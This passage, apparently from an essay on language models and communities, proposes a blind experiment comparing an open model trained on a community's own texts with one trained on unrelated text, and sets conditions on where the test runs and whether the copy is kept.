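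A small experiment could fill the largest gap in this evidence. A willing community could train two copies of an existing open model, one on its own texts and the other on the same amount of unrelated text. Members from different families and regions would compare the answers without knowing which copy produced them. The community could then tune both copies to defer to community sources and repeat the comparison, to see whether the tuning improved the answers more than the texts did. Because one copy would have learned the community's material, the test should run on machines the community controls, with an agreement from the start on whether to keep or destroy that copy.
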